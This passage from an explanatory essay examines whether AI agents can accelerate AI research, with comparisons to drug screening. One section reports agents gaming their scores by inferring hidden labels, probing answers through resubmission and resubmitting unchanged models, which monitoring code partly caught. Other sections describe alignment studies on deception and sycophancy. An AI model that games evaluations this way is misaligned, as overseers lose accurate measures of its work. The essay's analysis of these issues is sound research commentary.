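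Both models were small, with half a billion and four billion parameters. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding data, but another worked on mathematics but failed on coding. The researchers then used Anthropic's own training system to try a method on Claude Sonnet 4 that had previously scored 0.78. It gained half a point, which was within the noise.

That was one attempt with one method, and Wen and colleagues suspect they could have got more useful information out of the larger model. They also describe the opposite error. Ideas based on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) mostly failed because the small models weren't capable enough to benefit, but they might work on more capable models. A search on small models would miss these ideas, much as a test on bacteria in a dish would have missed Prontosil.

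### Ten alignment failures in small models

The best evidence that results do transfer comes from research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten kinds of bad behaviour that public benchmarks can measure, including deception, giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs, and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each behaviour, five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods and tried each in a run of about 30 minutes on one GPU, using models with two to seven billion parameters.

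The agents optimised three to five benchmarks at once. A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement it achieved. A separate program combined the scores with a geometric mean, which falls below the ordinary average when scores are uneven. Scores of 80%, 80% and 10% average 57%, but their geometric mean is 40%. A method that left any benchmark unimproved scored zero overall.

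For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untreated model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing kept their benefit on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They also did better than the untreated models in nearly all tests with Petri, a tool that holds simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. Using several benchmarks seems to have mattered, because methods the agents optimised on only one didn't generalise. Benchmarks from different sources are likely to have different flaws, which is also the reason to use dissimilar assays in drug research.

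Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 experienced researchers, who wrote 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. Each researcher had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to pass it. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the researchers closed 20%.

However, the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods. Even if all 150 had been equally good, measurement noise would have put the top score about 2.6 standard deviations above its true value. The comparison is therefore better evidence for the value of repeated testing than for the quality of the agents' ideas.

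In a more ambitious test, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a stronger model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 raised the model's alignment score in Petri to 65%. The released Opus 4.8, which had gone through all of Anthropic's alignment training, scored 72%. But Sonnet 5 had been optimising the model's Petri score, so this wasn't an independent test.

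Chen and colleagues tested only their selected methods on the larger models, so the transfer results show that a winning method still beats no treatment there, but not that it would still beat the methods it outperformed on the small model. If most of the leading methods do some good, the winner will probably help even when the small-scale test ranks them almost at random. The 11% speed-up that Karpathy's changes gave a somewhat larger model has the same limitation.

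Machine-learning researchers could measure ρ directly, which drug researchers can't safely do. They would take a random sample of ideas, including bad ones, and try each at both sizes. If 30 ideas gave a ρ of 0.6, the true value would probably lie between about 0.3 and 0.8, so a precise estimate would need hundreds of ideas. Testing that many is affordable for small and medium-sized models. For the largest models, even 30 full training runs would cost far too much, so researchers have to extrapolate from smaller ones.

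### Gaming the score

Some high scores in these searches came from tricks the researchers had not predicted. Wen and colleagues found that on the mathematics data, the most common answer to a problem was often correct, so an agent could work out the labels without using the weak model. On the coding data, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Agents also extracted hidden labels by changing their answer to one test question, resubmitting, and seeing whether the score rose.

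A false hit in a drug screen arises in much the same way. A compound scores well for a reason unrelated to what the researchers want, for example because it absorbs the light that the assay measures.

But gaming can get worse as agents search, whereas the share of interfering compounds in a library doesn't rise as a robot screens it. An agent chooses its next experiment partly from its earlier scores, so it may repeat a trick that worked, and agents that share results can copy one another's tricks. Wen and colleagues found that limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely strict, around ten over hundreds of hours of work.

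Chen and colleagues had more success by combining several defences. Their agents never saw the test questions, and a monitoring program had to approve the code for each method before training. A separate check of all 1,601 attempts found cheating in 39, or 2.4%. About two-thirds of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. Only one of the 39 attempts reached the top three on its leaderboard. The check may have missed some cheating, but the hidden benchmark gives some protection against it. The same trick is unlikely to work on the hidden benchmark, just as it would be unlikely to work on a second assay that uses a different physical method.

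### Open-ended research questions

Many research questions have no score to optimise. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when new data differ from the data a model was built to handle. Each agent ran on Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and additional GPU credits. The researchers who wrote the two papers graded the results.

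The agents ran hundreds of GPU-hours of experiments and solved nearly all the engineering problems without help. Their first hypotheses resembled the authors'. But the agents made little progress on either question, and their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

A major reason was that the agents gave up good ideas too early. They tested their hypotheses on small datasets, some of them artificial or hand-picked, and dropped the most ambitious ideas within ten hours. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five.

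These were probably false negatives. If an idea really improves results by half a standard deviation, a comparison with 20 examples in each group has only about a one in three chance of detecting the improvement, while 100 in each group would raise the chance to about 94%. A drug screen can miss some good compounds because a large library may contain others, but missing two-thirds of the good ideas is a bigger problem for an agent with only a handful of serious hypotheses. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

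The agents also used an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds of revision. They mostly responded by adding caveats to their papers instead of rethinking the research. The reviewer's verdicts agreed with the authors', but since both papers were bad, a reviewer that rejected everything would have agreed just as well.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways. Older models also struggled with somewhat better-defined problems. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) removed the main method from five published papers and asked a GPT-5 agent to find a method that beat the existing alternatives. The agent succeeded in one of 15 runs, although in that run it also beat the published method.

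Models have improved since these studies, but the newest still fall short on realistic work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

### Choosing between research proposals

When a good test is slow or expensive, researchers have to decide which ideas deserve one. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well models make this choice in AI safety. Ten researchers scored 135 proposals written by a Claude model. The benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was confident and rated one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale.

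Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose it 60% of the time, against 50% for guessing. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about ten points, so even that result is barely distinguishable from chance. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the top models on general agent benchmarks. In a November rerun, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it (Sarah Wang, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*).

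These percentages can be converted into correlations. If two sets of scores follow bell curves with a correlation of ρ, the probability p that they favour the same member of a random pair is

p = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

Solving for ρ gives ρ = sin(π(p − 1/2)). An agreement of 60% corresponds to a ρ of about 0.31, and 77% to about 0.75. In the best-of-N model, someone with a ρ of 0.75 who picks the best of ten proposals does as well as a model with a ρ of 0.31 that picks the best of about 6,000, so the model would need thousands of extra ideas to make up for its weaker judgement.

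The conversion depends on three assumptions:

- **Bell curves:** the scores of both judges, taken together, follow a normal distribution.
- **Random pairs:** the benchmark's pairs are typical. They aren't, because the selection favoured proposals that were far apart, which are easier to rank.
- **Expert preference as the truth:** the proposal that the researcher preferred really is the better one.

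The way the pairs were selected probably makes both correlations too high. If every selected pair differed by at least one standard deviation of the usual difference between two proposals, the same percentages would imply correlations of about 0.16 and 0.45. The researchers would keep their advantage but look much less reliable.

They may be even less reliable on ordinary proposals. Baig and colleagues found that researchers agreed only 53% of the time before discussing their scores and with no selection for confidence, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.09. The researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the researchers nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion.

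Experts can agree and still be wrong, since they may share the same fashions and mistakes. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a larger benchmark, with 1,099 machine-learning proposals, but it doesn't solve this problem because its labels also come from reviewers' opinions.

Models may do better when researchers set the problem and judge the results of experiments. For *TasteVal* (2026), a benchmark of this skill, researchers paid 24 experts to study the field for 4 to 16 hours each beforehand. At least two experts attempted each task with the same computing budget and AI coder, but they had to design and interpret their experiments without AI help. The best human attempt at each task became the baseline. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) cites analyses contending that AI's "experimental research taste" now exceeds a human expert baseline.

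That would be compatible with Baig and colleagues' result, because designing experiments for a given problem is different from choosing a direction. Hall and Myers found this contrast in political science, where the newest models designed better studies than a leading researcher's published ones but mostly failed to pick better questions.

### Proof checking as an exact test

In mathematics, a computer can check the final product itself. The proof checker Lean accepts a proof written in a formal language only if every step follows from the rules. In early November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence used AI to prove the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing. Its research system, which ran an unreleased Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About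 Quantum Speedups* (2026).

The conjecture implies that, for most random inputs, a quantum computer can't answer a yes-or-no question about data with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. Scott Aaronson, one of the two computer scientists it is named after, reports in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that Lean has certified the proof and that human experts have gone through it and understood it.

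When Lean checks whether a proof is valid, its ρ is 1 and its false positive rate is practically zero, so the probability argument behind the drug screens of the 1990s works as intended. If one attempt in 1,000 produces a valid proof and the attempts are independent, 5,000 attempts have a better than 99% chance of producing at least one, and Lean will identify it.

A slightly imperfect test would be much less useful. Suppose a reviewer accepted every valid proof and only 1% of the invalid ones. From 5,000 attempts, the reviewer would accept about five valid proofs and 50 invalid ones, and mathematicians would still have to sort them. With an exact test, more attempts don't add false hits. The search also ends when a proof passes, whereas a hit in a drug screen needs a decade or more of further work. Parallel search should therefore work best in fields with an exact test.

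In some machine-learning tasks, researchers can measure nearly what matters. People who optimise a GPU kernel want it to give correct results quickly, and they can test both its correctness and its speed. A kernel that is faster in the test is usually faster in use, although a test on a few inputs can miss errors that a proof would rule out.

Even an exact test leaves some of the earlier problems. Copies of one model may all miss the same idea. A checker that only accepts or rejects complete proofs also doesn't show how close a failed attempt came. Mathematicians can reduce this problem by splitting a proof into smaller results and checking each separately, so one agent can build on what another has proved.

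Lean also can't check whether the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. An agent could exploit a badly written statement by proving something trivial, so people still have to read the statement, though it is usually much shorter than the proof. They also still have to decide which theorems are worth proving, and there is no checker for that.

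## Arguments over whether AI research will meet the same limits

A mathematician with a proof checker could put a million AI agents to work on one theorem, but if they all tried the same argument, they would achieve no more than one agent. Economists' standard models of research leave out this problem and assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion however many there already are. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that this assumption becomes implausible once AI can multiply the number of researchers very quickly.

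### Trammell's ceiling on parallel work

Two identical factories make twice as many robots as one, but two teams that write the same paper add no more knowledge than one team. Extra researchers help only if someone can divide the work into different tasks and combine the results. Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, calls the means of doing this parallelization technology, and gives Anthropic's system for coordinating teams of agents as an example. In the model, useful research effort is the smaller of two quantities:

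useful effort = min(research inputs, the amount that parallelization technology can absorb)

No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many improvements at once, so better tools can raise the limit on how fast engineers can increase productivity. Trammell thinks researchers have usually been scarcer than the technology for coordinating them, but that automation could reverse this.

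Suppose AI does all the research. Better software then lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, and they improve the software further. Trammell describes three possible outcomes:

- If the ceiling rises at least as fast as research inputs, progress accelerates as the standard models predict.
- If it rises faster than technology in general but more slowly than research inputs, progress still accelerates, but less quickly.
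- If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once but can't keep raising it.

In a simplified example, the pace of progress depends heavily on how fast the ceiling rises. Suppose the ceiling initially allows technology to double in a year. If each doubling of technology also doubles the amount of progress the ceiling allows per year, every later doubling also takes a year, however many agents there are. If each doubling triples that amount, the second doubling takes eight months and the third a little over five, and in theory all the later doublings happen within three years of the start.

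Trammell names two bottlenecks in AI research. One is that many computations in a training run can't start until earlier ones finish, so more chips allow more runs at once but don't shorten each run in the same way. The other is coordination, since agents have to make different plans, learn from one another and combine their results. A company couldn't avoid both by trying every possible model at once. Even if each parameter had only two possible values, a model with ten trillion parameters would have 2^(10 trillion) versions, a number about three trillion digits long.

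Checking and combining results can already take longer than producing them. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) describe giving groups of agents a broad topic and telling them to make progress. Within weeks, the agents had written more notes, papers and proofs than the two researchers could review in months. The researchers found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, so the delay came from the volume of work rather than from obviously bad results.

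Trammell proposes measuring the ceiling by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as making the small language model NanoGPT train more efficiently, for a fixed period. Researchers could then see when extra agents start to duplicate work, and whether better coordination software delays that point. The fixed period helps separate the inefficiency of working in parallel from the growing difficulty of finding further improvements. Hambardzumyan made a small comparison of this kind, with one, two, four and eight agents, but Trammell is concerned with populations of up to a million.

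### Computing power for experiments

Agents also need chips to test their ideas. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports March 2024 interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that AI had replaced each employee with 30 copies that thought 30 times as fast. The company would have 900 times as much mental labour, while its computing power for experiments grew at the usual rate.

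Most of the researchers expected the running time of experiments to be the main limit, and one said a backlog was already waiting for computing power. They guessed progress would be between 2 and 20 times as fast. If every doubling of labour had the same proportional effect, each would speed up progress by only 7% to 36%.

The researchers also described ways to learn more from the same chips, such as removing subtle bugs, stopping poor experiments early and choosing better ones. They expected the largest gains in small experiments, where writing the code often takes longer than running it. But one warned that some methods work only in large models, so many small experiments can't always replace a large one. Forethought found the five researchers through its own contacts and thinks they best represent researchers who expect fairly fast progress. They spoke before today's research agents existed.

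Economists have a formula for combining two inputs that can only partly replace each other. With equal weights, it is

pace of progress = (½L^s + ½C^s)^(1/s)

L is research labour and C is computing power for experiments, both relative to today's levels. The more negative s is, the harder it is to make up for a shortage of one with more of the other. The table gives the pace of progress if computing power stays at today's level.

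| s | With 900 times the labour | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 17 times today's pace | 1,024 times |
| −0.2 | 10 times | 32 times |
| −0.5 | 3.7 times | 4 times |
| −1 | 2 times | 2 times |

The essay *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gives a similar limit, about 30 times today's pace, when s is −0.2. It also quotes Epoch AI's admission that "there's no good estimate of this key parameter". The interviewees' guesses fit several rows of the table, so they don't settle the question either.

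Ho and Whitfill, also writing for Epoch AI, ask whether the feedback loop would sustain itself. They estimate r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when research inputs double once. If AI supplies the research, each round of improvement speeds up the next when r is above 1, and the process fades when r is below 1. Their estimates for three areas of AI fall on both sides of 1, with wide margins of error.

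By their estimates, software efficiency at OpenAI roughly tripled each year while a combined measure of staff and computing power grew about 3.2-fold, which gives an r of about 0.96. But if the number of AI researchers grows and computing power doesn't, only part of the input is growing. Under one standard assumption, this divides every estimate of r by three and puts them all below 1. The data are poor, however. For example, they leave out university research that the companies use.

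### Reasons to expect continued acceleration

Forethought argues in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that AI which could do all AI research might keep accelerating progress on a fixed stock of chips. Software had been improving faster than research effort was growing, which implies an r above 1. Much of the disagreement comes from how research effort is measured. Forethought used the number of human researchers, while the less favourable estimates also count computing power.

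Forethought accepts that limited computing power and months-long training runs would slow progress, but thinks better software could ease both constraints. It estimates that the efficiency of training language models doubles about every six months. A result that takes four months of training today would take two months on the same chips half a year from now. Experiments would also need less computing power, so the same chips could test more ideas each year. But this works only if researchers use the efficiency gains to shorten their experiments, and AI companies have often used them to train more capable models instead.

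*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* compares a normal AI company with an imaginary one whose researchers are much slower. It argues that anyone who expects the slow company to do much worse should also expect a large gain from speeding researchers up. Its best guess is that a company with 200,000 copies of the best human researcher, each working 50 times as fast, would make progress 20 times faster. The two changes need not have equal effects, though, because a slow company may leave chips idle, while a fast one may already be using them all.

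Agents should be easier to coordinate than people. Trammell points out that new copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and experiment records without years of training. He thinks this could raise the ceiling a lot, but only once. *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* makes a similar argument and includes a reply that models retrained separately for different tasks can't easily be merged again. Identical agents also share biases, but Trammell expects developers to make them more varied eventually.

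Very large groups of agents have already solved hard problems. In September 2026, about 10,000 OpenAI agents took 88 hours to prove that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. Checking the proof in Lean took another 17 hours, according to Gusev and Bernal Neira. Without a matching run of 1,000 agents, we can't tell how much the other 9,000 added.

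Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has given evidence that AI progress depends less on ever-larger training runs than many people assumed. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he writes that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in model capabilities. Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. But Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, so they might not have found the same ones with a fixed stock of chips.

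Part of the measured algorithmic progress may also depend on growing training runs, because some methods work better at larger scales. In a hypothetical example from Davidson (2026), *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, a company's new methods look 3.3 times as efficient as the old ones in a larger training run, but only 2.5 times as efficient at last year's scale. Using the second figure lowers the estimate of r by about a quarter. Davidson thinks the real effect is probably small, because companies measure their progress every few months and their training runs don't grow much between measurements. But the estimates of r are so close to 1 that even a modest correction could matter.

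### The speed-up at Anthropic

The most direct evidence comes from METR, an independent research group that spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying how AI affects research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimates Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credits AI with 80% of the acceleration. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

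The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's investigators found most informative. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), this included the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check the finding that matters most here.

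Critics question how much of the speed-up AI caused. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more computing power for their experiments. In Tadepalli's formula, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45, so doubling labour alone makes progress 1.46 times as fast, while doubling both makes it twice as fast. Allowing for the extra computing power reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

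The blogger nostalgebraist suggests in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that Anthropic's speed-up may be a delayed version of the one OpenAI had in 2024. OpenAI's pace also roughly doubled that year, when it introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length, and coding agents were then too weak to have caused the change. If Anthropic's speed-up had the same cause, it would not necessarily keep building on itself.

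Figures from OpenAI also suggest that most of the extra AI work isn't leading to more experiments. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, reports that, per researcher, OpenAI used 124 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. The extra tokens may have improved the experiments or gone to other work, but a shortage of chips for experiments would produce the same pattern.

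### How AI research differs from drug research

These arguments rest mainly on growth models and data about AI. Drug research offers a separate comparison because one part of the work became hundreds of times cheaper.

| Feature | Drug research | AI research |
|---|---|---|
| One round of experiments | Weeks or months | Minutes for a small model, months for a leading one |
| Final test | Human trials, at about $64 million per candidate entering them | A full training run, at perhaps $170 million |
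| Changes after early results | Easy in the laboratory, very limited in human trials | Possible at nearly every stage |
| Official approval | Required before sale | Not required in the United States |
| Earlier successes | Compete with new drugs as cheap generics | Compete with new models, but also help researchers build them |

Short cycles are AI research's clearest advantage. A chemist who finishes a round every month completes 48 in four years, about as long as James Black's team worked before it found a lead. An agent using five-minute training runs completes 48 in four hours. AI researchers can therefore do much of their searching in sequence instead of in one enormous batch. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts mathematics and program search, where checking a candidate costs almost nothing, with biomedical research, where each test is slow,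 costly and only partly informative. AI research falls between them because its small tests are quick but don't always predict results in large models.

The final tests in the two fields are closer in cost than one might expect. The drug figure is an average over all candidates that enter trials, most of which drop out before the expensive later phases. The AI figure is based on an assumed 10^26 operations at about $2 per GPU-hour, roughly what SkyPilot paid, and excludes the cost of staff and failed runs.

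The larger difference is that drug trials fail more often than full training runs, and a failed drug is usually less useful than a disappointing model. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market, and most of those are then worth little. A full training run usually produces a working model, even if it is disappointing. Engineers can also compare the model's loss during training with forecasts from smaller runs, and stop if something is wrong. But a full run usually combines many changes, so a good result doesn't show which of them helped.

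When the final test has limited capacity, better tools for the earlier steps mostly lengthen the queue for it. In *The Power of the Gatekeeper*, Pearlman (2026) compares Phase II trials to a slow toll booth that delays fast and slow cars alike, and expects AI to bring more drug candidates to the trials without speeding them up. AI companies could have the same problem if agents produce far more promising ideas than the companies can test at full scale.

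AI researchers also have more freedom to change course. A drug company that finds a flaw in its molecule during Phase II has to make a new molecule and repeat the safety tests. An AI company can correct many faults in the later stages of training, or release an improved version a few months later. The screens of the 1990s were even less flexible, because their libraries were fixed.

Regulation now slows drug research much more than AI research, but that could change. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross each limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Such limits would add a step that a company could shorten only by getting better at understanding and monitoring its models, not just by running more training experiments. Kaplan welcomes work on shared measures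 but thinks loss has drawbacks as a basis for limits. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes publishing how much of its research AI does and how it divides its computing power.

Past successes make further progress harder in both drug discovery and AI research, but in AI they also help. A generic blood-pressure drug lowers the value of the next one and doesn't help chemists find it. A better training method becomes part of the next model, which may then help with the research. But a new idea has to improve on a model that already includes the earlier ones, so the remaining gains tend to be smaller and harder to detect. If a gain is half as large, researchers need about four times as many runs to tell it from chance.

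### Falling returns and total progress

Progress can become much more expensive without slowing. The drug industry's output per dollar fell about a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, but the number of drugs approved each year held roughly steady because spending grew by about 8% a year. Returns in AI have been falling far faster by the same kind of measure.

Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI imply about 1.6 doublings of software efficiency a year, while research inputs grew 3.2-fold a year. The number of doublings per unit of input therefore halved about every seven months, whereas the number of new drugs per dollar halved about every nine years. Software still improved steadily because inputs grew fast enough to offset the falling returns. These figures assume a constant rate of improvement, so they can't show whether it was speeding up or slowing down.

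AI research is more vulnerable if growth in research inputs stops. With an r of 0.96, software efficiency eventually grows at 0.96 times the growth rate of those inputs. If inputs grew by 8% a year, as drug spending did, efficiency would in the long run grow by less than 8% a year, instead of tripling. No company can triple its staff and chips every year indefinitely, so maintaining the present pace will eventually require AI agents to supply more of the growth in inputs.

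AI may not speed up research enough for progress to keep accelerating. Naam (2026) estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the feedback from better AI to faster research would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Naam still expects "incredibly rapid AI progress" compared with nearly any other technology. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* relays Tom Cunningham's related point that AI can do research entirely on its own and still have diminishing returns.

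If measurements showed that AI had doubled the pace of research, that could be the start of a continuing acceleration or a single gain that fades as the easier improvements run out. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports no consensus among experts on whether AI progress is more likely to accelerate or level off. It warns that new data may not resolve the disagreement, because the two sides start from different assumptions about how AI research works.
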